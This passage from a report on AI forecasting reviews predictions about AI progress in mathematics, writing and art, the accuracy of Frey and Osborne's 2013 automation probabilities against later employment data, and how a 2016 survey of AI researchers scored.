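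Christiano had also given less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests, and under his definition none did. He counted problem 6, which is usually the hardest, unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. In 2025 his rule selected problem 6, the one that both companies' systems missed. Including this forecast at 4 percent lowers his average score to 0.42.

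Christiano correctly predicted that AI would not solve the hardest Olympiad problems by the end of 2025, but he underestimated how well it could do without solving them. He had written beforehand that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

### Research mathematics

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best models solved less than 2 percent. The Fields medallist Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the time.

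Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from survey respondents who had answered before the announcement. That comparison makes the forecasters look worse than they were, because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored only about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it.

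AI then improved quickly. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a more difficult set, Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5 percent. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI solutions to unsolved research problems, at least three of them "Fields Medal level" according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Tao's forecast is hard to score because he gave no probability, "several years" is vague, and OpenAI's problems were not the ones he had seen. But a problem that every mathematician who tried has failed to solve is usually harder than a benchmark problem, so less than two years after his remark, AI could probably solve the problems he saw. If "several" means at least three, that was about a year sooner than he forecast.

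#### Problems that nobody had solved

Many people accepted that AI was good at benchmarks, which use problems with known answers, but doubted that it could do original mathematics. For a while they were right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in Live Science that none of these systems had ever told mathematicians something interesting they didn't already know. In July 2026, after Anthropic's AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra dating from 1939, he told Fortune (2026) that it was "a big day".

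Other assessments went out of date even faster. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems", at a time when no leading journal had published a proof that cited the use of a language model. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI was at about the level of contest problems, a view that The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) called obsolete by May. Both assessments described the AI of the day, so they should not be counted as failed predictions. Litt did make a forecast in March 2025, when he bet at odds of 3 to 1 that AI would not be able, by 2030, to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to that of human experts, but within a year he expected to lose the bet.

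OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions amount to about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures.

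Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses that week. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

The Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took another six weeks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and posted the proof on 20 November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) had mentioned an earlier attempt by Claude at the same problem and argued that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That claim is still defensible, because mathematicians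 do more than prove theorems, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting which theorems AI would soon prove.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AIs or people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and thinks this has no precedent in the history of science.

### Writers and artists

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave writers and authors 3.8 percent, fine artists 4.2 percent and graphic designers 8.2 percent, largely because they thought engineers did not know how to automate creative intelligence.

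AI has since become much better at imitating human poetry and art. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) tested 1,634 people on poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. Participants correctly identified which were which 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In an online test that the blogger Scott Alexander ran the same year, about 11,000 people tried to tell AI pictures from human ones, and the median score was 60 percent. Neither test was very demanding for the AI, because most of the poetry readers were not experts and Alexander left out AI pictures that were obviously artificial.

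Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Students from leading American creative-writing programmes competed with AI models at imitating 50 well-known authors, in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only ordinary instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the students' versions. But when the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81, the experts preferred the model's. This shows that AI can produce short pieces of the kind that many writers sell, but not that it can replace novelists, because a good novel is much harder to write than a good page.

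The accuracy of the 2013 probabilities therefore depends on whether they refer to the whole occupation or only its central task. No program does everything an illustrator or a journalist does. The 3.8 percent probability for writers has a Brier score of about 0.001 so far if automation means doing the whole job, and 0.93 if producing publishable text is enough.

### Did they lose work?

Too-early forecasts about radiologists and lawyers look worst when judged by employment. Too-late forecasts deserve the same test, and the result is much less dramatic than the change in what AI can do. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, put the 2013 probabilities beside US employment figures. These are some of the occupations that involve writing or mathematics:

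| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | +4% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | −16% |
| Editors | 5.5% | −1% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 6.7% | −6% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |

These figures show no collapse among writers, but they come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, and most American writers and fine artists work for themselves. The row for reporters also looks unreliable, because the same data show their average pay rising 70 percent in five years, which is hard to believe. The 2018 revision of job codes, which merged reporters with better-paid broadcast analysts, may explain the rise. Newspapers were also cutting staff long before chatbots.

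Studies of freelancers find clearer losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked freelancers on the marketplace Upwork before and after new AI tools came out, and compared those in occupations exposed to the tools with the rest. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who did writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. After the release of the main image generators, those who did design and similar work got 3.7 percent fewer jobs and earned 9.4 percent less. Freelancers with good reputations also lost work and income.

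In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu instead counted job posts, using more than a million from another large marketplace up to July 2023. Relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do, posts for writing fell by about 30 percent, and posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent. These drops are much larger than those on Upwork, probably in part because the Upwork study followed people who were still finding work, while a count of posts also includes jobs that nobody got. Both studies could overstate the losses if clients spent the money they saved on the kinds of work used for comparison, since demand for that work would then rise.

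Evidence from outside these marketplaces is mixed. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though members who had lost work were probably more likely to respond. But American employers had a little over 210,000 graphic designers on their payrolls in both 2019 and 2023.

Freelance writers and designers lost work within months of the tools' release, while those with permanent jobs mostly kept them, at least until 2024. Painters and other fine artists rarely work for an employer or through freelance marketplaces, and there is no good measure of whether they lost work. The two freelance studies cover much weaker AI than today's, and they can't show whether the losses have since grown.

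#### Jobs for mathematicians

The 16 percent fall among mathematicians had almost nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't show that Frey and Osborne's 4.7 percent estimate was wrong. The fall ended two years before AI could do much original mathematics. It also amounts to only roughly 400 jobs, because the government's category covers around 2,500 people, mostly in government and industry. University mathematicians, who are far more numerous, are counted as teachers.

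It is too soon to know what has happened to mathematicians' jobs. American universities made most of their offers for autumn 2026 in the first months of the year, before the wave of AI proofs, and the next round is still under way. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports a survey by doctoral students at MIT, in which 70 percent of early-career mathematicians were reconsidering an academic future and 76.3 percent expected more trouble finding an academic post. Worried people are probably more likely to answer such a survey. If students leave because they expect no jobs, the number of mathematicians would fall even if universities still wanted to hire them.

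Some mathematicians have also made forecasts. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, predict that AI will shift the profession towards understanding and explaining mathematics rather than make it obsolete. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, because a list of papers no longer shows much about a candidate. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, cite Tao's observation that careers and PhD programmes grew up around the scarcity of proofs. That scarcity is ending, but universities also pay mathematicians to teach, and student numbers don't depend on who proves theorems. None of these forecasts includes a date or a number, so in ten years they will be as hard to score as Susskind's.

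### Forecasts recorded beforehand

This section collects forecasts that predicted abilities later than they arrived, so it may make the same mistake as Keenable, whose list includes only failures. Mathematics, for example, gets attention because AI's progress in it was surprising. The best protection is to count every forecast in sets that were fixed before the results were known.

Steinhardt's contest was one. It covered four benchmarks, and mathematics was the only one with a huge error:

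| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10: recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was faster than forecast on three benchmarks and slower on one. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. If those ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside them would have been about 5 percent. The true figure is higher, because both misses came from the same improvement in language models.

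The forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was slightly below his median, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it. Forecasters had missed one very large jump, but at least some of them adjusted, so they did not always expect progress in mathematics too late.

Other recorded forecasts are also mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* analyses 38 resolved questions from a large 2022 tournament, whose participants also underestimated AI at mathematics. One of the predictions Planned Obsolescence (2026) published that January was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By the summer the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the case more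 ambiguous. *2025 in AI predictions*, however, checked a collection of forecasts about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. It notes that people who publish bold near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

These records support the claim that forecasters expected AI's mathematical abilities to arrive later than they did, even after allowing for the attention that surprises get. They do not support a general rule that AI arrives sooner than people expect. Nobody seems to have run a comparable contest for writers and artists. The closest substitute is the set of probabilities from 2013. Frey and Osborne published all 702 of them, so readers can check whether the low scores for creative work were typical.

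## The Frey and Osborne probabilities for 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the best-known attempt to forecast automation across a whole economy. It gives a probability of computerisation for 702 American occupations, from 0.28 percent for recreational therapists to 99 percent for telemarketers, with low scores for writers and artists. Most people know only its headline estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Researchers later used the probabilities to predict job losses in Australia, Japan, Germany and 40 developing countries, as Coelli and Borland (2019) note in *Behind the headline number*.

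### How the study worked

Frey and Osborne began with descriptions of occupations from the 2010 version of O*NET. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job, given enough data, and 0 if not. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought all its tasks could be automated, though the group tried to allow for ways of simplifying the tasks first, as builders do when they make parts of a house in a factory. The group gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and a 0 to the other 33, including physicians, lawyers and clergy.

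To get from 70 occupations to 702, Frey and Osborne identified three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that they expected to remain hard for computers over the next decade or two. Nine O*NET ratings stood for them:

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
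| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

Most of these ratings measure the level of skill a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and performing open-heart surgery is high.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then worked out how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f* and converts the score into a probability:

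*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2.75 gives about 94 percent, and −3.3 gives about 3.5 percent. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. An occupation that resembles cashiers and file clerks therefore gets a high probability. One that resembles none of the 70 labelled occupations gets a score near 0, so a probability near 50 percent may only reflect a lack of similar occupations among the 70.

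Frey and Osborne also used the classifier to rescore the 70 labelled occupations and correct mistakes, because they accepted that some of their labels might be wrong. Waiters had a label of 0 but scored 94 percent, and surveyors had a label of 1 but scored 38 percent. But the new score for waiters could equally mean that the nine ratings leave out something about waiting tables that the experts had noticed.

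As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier 100 times on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. On average, it scored a random automatable occupation higher than a random non-automatable one about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts applied their labels consistently, but not that the labels were right, because experts who wrongly believed that every office job was automatable would have passed too.

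Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 percent and low-risk if it was below 30 percent. The high-risk occupations employed 47 percent of American workers, and the low-risk ones employed 33 percent.

### What they claimed

The 47 percent figure is a claim about what technology could do. It covers jobs that were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which puts the deadline between 2023 and 2033. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, as well as the possibility that automating some of a worker's tasks would free up time for other tasks.

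Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the high-risk occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected a first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support staff, followed by a slowdown until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks. People understandably took this as a forecast of job losses. Even Handel (2022), in an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes the study as forecasting a 47 percent decline in the total number of jobs over 20 years.

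### Problems with the method

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, think the weakest part of the study is the labelling. Their main example is accountants and auditors, whom the experts labelled fully automatable. The occupation's tasks in O*NET include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about financial matters and designing record-keeping systems, none of which a computer could do unaided in 2013. Coelli and Borland also object to the assumption that data would be available, because collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations that the experts labelled automatable, 12 involve at least an average amount of information collection.

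They wrote in 2019 that interpreting information was usually considered beyond AI. That argument is now out of date, because language models do a good deal of this work. The label for accountants may therefore seem more accurate in 2033 than it did in 2019. It was still wrong, because the experts were asked about the technology of the time.

The results also contradict Frey and Osborne's theory about manual work. If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need more of it should have lower probabilities of automation, but Coelli and Borland found the reverse. Occupations with a probability near 100 percent had manual-dexterity ratings about 1.1 points higher than those near 0, a large gap given that the average rating among the 70 labelled occupations was only 1.8. Coelli and Borland attribute this mainly to the labels. The experts labelled 11 routine manual occupations and classified all but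 plumbers as automatable. A classifier trained on those examples will tend to classify manual work as automatable unless it also requires originality or social skill, which is probably why roofers got 90 percent and carpet installers 87.

The headline figure depends heavily on where one draws the line for high risk. Coelli and Borland recalculated it for several thresholds, using employment figures that leave out the self-employed:

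| Threshold for "high risk" | Share of US jobs above it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% (Frey and Osborne's choice) | 48% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |

The 70 percent cutoff is arbitrary. The share of jobs that the study implies will become automatable is the average probability over all jobs. The shares in the table imply that this average is more than half, so it is higher than 47 percent.

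Coelli and Borland are also sceptical of the two waves. Frey and Osborne inferred them because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. But a classifier of this kind tends to produce that pattern when about half of its examples have each label, so the pattern is weak evidence of when jobs will be automated.

Economists working for the OECD looked at tasks and reached a much lower estimate of 9 percent. According to Coelli and Borland, it is lower mainly because the survey behind it sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations, so the estimate does not show that workers within the same occupation face very different risks.

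### What happened to the jobs

For lawyers, accountants, programmers and related occupations, the probabilities can be set beside the changes in employment from 2010, the year of Frey and Osborne's employment data, to 2023, the earliest deadline:

| Occupation | Probability | Change in US jobs, 2010–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | +18% |
| Software developers | 4.2% (applications), 13% (systems) | about +85% |
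| Computer programmers | 48% | −62% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | +28% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +43% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | about −12% |

The two lowest probabilities look accurate, but two of the three occupations with probabilities above 90 percent grew strongly. The 94 percent for accountants has a Brier score of 0.88 if it was a forecast that computers would be able to do the whole job by 2023, but it can't be scored yet if the forecast was for 2033.

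Six occupations are too few to judge 702 probabilities. Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in employment between 2013 and 2018 for 701 occupations, leaving out only hunters and trappers, for whom there were no employment figures. They deliberately set a low bar. Since many other things affect employment, they asked only whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew faster. Giving large occupations more weight, they found this relationship:

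growth in percent = 13.0 − 6.59 × probability

Occupations with a probability near 0 grew by about 13 percent on average, and those with a probability near 1 grew by about 6 percent. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

The relationship weakened when Coelli and Borland accounted for an older idea, that computers mostly replace routine work. They sorted occupations by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or mental, as economists had done since 2003. The coefficient shrank from −6.59 to −2.69, with a standard error of 2.85, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Jobs in routine office and sales work grew by only about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had rated 81 percent of these office and sales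 jobs high-risk. The jobs did grow more slowly than most, as the probabilities implied, but the much simpler method of sorting jobs by type of work would have led to the same prediction.

High-risk occupations as a whole grew by about 7.4 percent in those five years, compared with 10.9 percent for the rest. One of the largest errors was for personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home. Frey and Osborne gave them a 74 percent probability of automation, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

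Dexterity seems to have offered some protection, but the evidence is mixed. Occupations in the bottom third for perception and manipulation grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle third, as the theory of bottlenecks would suggest, but the top third did no better than the middle.

#### The OECD's test

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of 38 broad occupation groups and 18 percent in the safer half. The OECD concluded that its estimates of risk had been good predictors of growth.

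Those estimates came from the OECD, not from Frey and Osborne. According to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), the OECD built on their work but assessed the tasks within each job, and classed 14 percent of jobs as highly vulnerable, meaning at least a 70 percent chance of automation. The OECD put the share at 10 percent for the United States. The result therefore supports the general approach more than the 702 probabilities. The averages also count small and large groups equally. Food preparation assistants were a striking exception. They were the riskiest group, with half of their jobs at high risk, but they grew faster than every other group except computing professionals.

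Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. One possible reason is that automation raised productivity and lowered prices, which increased demand, but the OECD says this needs more research.

#### Occupations that writers on automation called threatened

Handel instead checked employment in the jobs that four widely cited works on automation had used as examples. Earlier computers had left eleven of these jobs largely unaffected, so any losses in them would point to robots or AI. The number of radiologists, one of the eleven, rose by 15 percent per decade between 2000 and 2019, according to American Medical Association figures. The other ten together grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice the rate for all jobs. The number of translators and interpreters rose by 49 percent.

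Some occupations on the list did shrink. The number of maids and cleaners fell slightly, and the number of surgeons fell by 30 percent, though Handel thinks the drop in surgeons probably had nothing to do with robots.

Handel's comparison tests what people were saying about automation, and only partly tests Frey and Osborne's forecasts. Frey and Osborne had given translators only a 38 percent probability of automation and surgeons less than 1 percent. But five of Handel's ten occupations were in their high-risk group: fast-food workers, landscapers, heavy-truck drivers, forklift drivers, and labourers who move freight and stock. Total employment in these five grew by 19 percent in Handel's figures. The comparison begins five years before the study was published, but it shows no sign that these jobs were about to disappear.

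#### The years to 2024

High-risk occupations did worse in the most recent test than in any earlier one. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, but rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. Among high-risk occupations, the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and the number of models rose by 131 percent.

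These averages are not very reliable because they cover only 70 occupations, of which 36 were high-risk, 18 moderate and 16 low. The sample combines two lists by Microsoft researchers, one of the occupations where AI was most applicable and one of those where it was least applicable, so it leaves out everything in between. Broady and colleagues also gave every occupation the same weight, so a few thousand people who work as models count as much as millions of customer service representatives.

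Excluding the occupation of model, the high-risk average would be −6 percent, the same as for moderate risk. The median, which extreme cases affect much less, was about −4 percent for high-risk occupations and slightly above zero for low-risk ones, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 11. The period also includes the pandemic.

Frey and Osborne were right that the number of telemarketers, who shared the highest probability in the study, would shrink, but automation does not seem to have caused most of the decline. The number halved between 2008 and 2018, and BLS researchers attributed most of that fall to caller ID and do-not-call registries.

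### The order was better than the scale

The three tests that compare riskier with safer occupations agree about which did better:

| Test | Years | Riskier occupations | Safer occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–2018 | +7% | +11% |
| OECD (its own measure of risk) | 2012–2019 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues (70 occupations) | 2019–2024 | −3% | +8% |

So the ranking held some information, even if much of it amounted to knowing that routine office work was in decline.

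The change was far smaller than many readers took the study to predict. If the high-risk jobs had been disappearing at a steady rate that would eliminate them by 2033, a quarter would have gone by 2018, but their number grew. Handel calculates that losing 44 percent of jobs in 20 years would require a fall of 25 percent per decade, and occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018 had employed only 9 percent of workers at the start. Frey and Osborne did not predict losses on that scale, but anyone who used their probabilities to predict them was badly wrong, at least up to 2024.

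### Official projections as a baseline

Frey and Osborne pointed out that the BLS's ten-year projections assumed normal technological progress and no breakthroughs. For most of the following decade, that assumption worked fairly well. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the projections for 2012 to 2022 correctly predicted growth or decline for 77 percent of occupational groups.

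The 2013 probabilities do worse if one treats high risk as a forecast that an occupation will shrink and low risk as a forecast that it will grow. In Broady and colleagues' data, this rule is right for 29 of 52 occupations, or 56 percent. The comparison is rough because the years and occupations differ and because Frey and Osborne never proposed this rule.

The BLS was much less good at predicting how large the changes would be. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that its projections have historically underestimated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two or three. It expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23 percent, for example, and the number grew by 553 percent. Handel's figures for 2008 to 2018 show the same pattern:

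| Occupation | BLS projection | Actual change | Frey and Osborne's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translators and interpreters | +22% | +49% | 38% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% | 48% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | 99% |

The BLS got the direction right in all three cases. Across all the occupations Handel examined, its errors nearly cancelled out, with projected growth of 7.8 percent and actual growth of 7.5 percent. Its projections were therefore a better guide than Frey and Osborne's scores to whether a large group of jobs would survive. But they would have led a telemarketer in 2008 to expect a mild decline, and Frey and Osborne's score would have been a more useful warning if it had existed then.

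### What is not due until 2033

None of these tests includes employment after 2024, and the longer deadline is still seven years away. The BLS projects that the United States will have 174.6 million jobs in 2033, with employment growing by 0.4 percent a year from 2023, compared with 1.3 percent a year in the previous decade. This is also a forecast, and the BLS advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of its projected changes than to the exact figures.

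Frey and Osborne's high-risk group covered about 65 million jobs. For all of them to disappear by 2033, employers would have to eliminate more than 9 million a year from now on, which looks very unlikely. But the claim about what machines would be able to do could come true even if none of these jobs disappeared.

The order in which Frey and Osborne expected machines to overcome the bottlenecks can already be judged. They expected gradual progress on dexterity and thought creative and social intelligence would take longest. Robots have improved, and Broady and colleagues describe a humanoid that recovers after dropping an object, one of the failures that Frey and Osborne had listed. But language models became good at writing, and at least at written tests of social skill, before robots could do most manual jobs. In a 2025 study at the University of Geneva, several models averaged 82 percent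 on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56 percent for people. If machines can do 47 percent of American jobs by 2033, many of those jobs will probably be ones that Frey and Osborne considered safe.

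## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting crowds

Frey and Osborne relied on a small group of machine-learning researchers to label their 70 occupations. In May and June 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, worked with colleagues at Oxford and Yale to put similar questions to a much larger group. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the main results.

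Most of the questions concerned 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a history essay for a high-school class. Each researcher estimated when four randomly chosen tasks would become feasible, so each task got only 24 to 52 answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This is a rather lenient test of capability, because the machine doesn't have to exist yet.

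Some of the researchers instead estimated when machines would be able to do the jobs of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. The standard was stricter for these occupations, since unaided machines had to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave even odds of this happening by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. The researchers expected their own job to last longer. When they were asked for the year with even odds, their median answer was 50 years away.

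### Levermore's score after six and a half years

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the forecasts for the 32 tasks in a post for AI Impacts. He used the answers of respondents who had estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a lab could achieve it within a year, so he checked what the forecasts implied for five and a half years after the survey.

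He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers had expected about 9. He first calculated their Brier score as 0.19 and soon revised it to 0.21. According to the revised version of his post on GreaterWrong, the score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to come 1.5 times sooner.

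To get these scores, Levermore rounded the probability for each task to 10, 50 or 90 percent. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten. A straight line between those points gives about 24 percent after five and a half years, but Levermore used 10. He thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Straight-line estimates give 9.2 expected milestones and a Brier score of about 0.22.

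The rulings on which tasks AI could do mattered more. Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 and explaining a program's moves in a game. The forecast for StarCraft was 50 percent, so its score was the same either way. The revision from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore came entirely from his decision that AI could explain its moves after all. He also ruled that AI could not yet write a history essay that would earn high grades, which readers disputed. One of them asked a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and it got 5 out of 9. Levermore was 90 percent confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met.

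Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. They were close on the number of milestones that would be reached but much less accurate about which ones. A forecaster who gave every task a 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would have matched their score of 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks were more likely to be achieved. Levermore thought their main mistake was to expect too much progress in games and robotics and too little in writing and coding.

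### The ten-year questions

The remaining respondents were instead asked for the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The ten-year period ended in mid-2026. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers. The judgements below are this report's, not AI Impacts', and cover only the 12 tasks and four occupations for which the outcome seems clear.

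| Task or occupation | Median chance by 2026 | Feasible? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from another angle | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Sort unfamiliar images into classes | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
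| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Write simple Python programs | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended questions that are easy to look up | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
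| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Truck driver | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Retail salesperson | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Surgeon | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| AI researcher | 0% | No | 0.00 |

Levermore had already judged that AI could do nine of these tasks, leaving translation, the essay and the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Language models now translate between the major languages at least as well as an untrained bilingual person. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a national high-school exam in American history, which includes essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The researchers' combined forecast for the Putnam was 2050, about 24 years too late.

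The average Brier score is 0.32 for the tasks and 0.09 for the occupations. Neither average fairly measures the accuracy of the whole survey. Nearly all the tasks with clear outcomes are ones that AI has performed, because a single demonstration can prove that a task is feasible but the lack of one proves little. The survey's highest probability, 90 percent, was for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. No program had done that by 2023, but perhaps only because no leading lab had tried.

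One task without a ruling is proving theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously". The median respondent gave it a 5 percent chance. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, but people posed most of them, and the task requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. If the task counts as feasible, the forecast scores 0.90, the same as the forecast for the Putnam.

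A fairer test uses all 32 tasks. The median probabilities add up to 12.9, which implies that about 13 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026. At least 12 were. If two or more of the other 20 were also feasible, the researchers expected too few. That seems very likely, since Levermore had already counted one of those 20, explaining game moves, as met in 2023.

But the respondents who gave years instead of probabilities were more optimistic. With straight lines drawn between the points they gave, their answers imply more than 18 feasible tasks by the same date. Reaching that number would require at least six of the 20 unsettled tasks to be feasible. The survey could therefore have been too pessimistic or too optimistic about 2026, depending on which half of the respondents is used.

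### How the wording moves the answer

In 2016, researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. The median respondent asked for a year gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years. The median respondent asked for a probability put the chance of this at 30 percent, although the two answers should have agreed.

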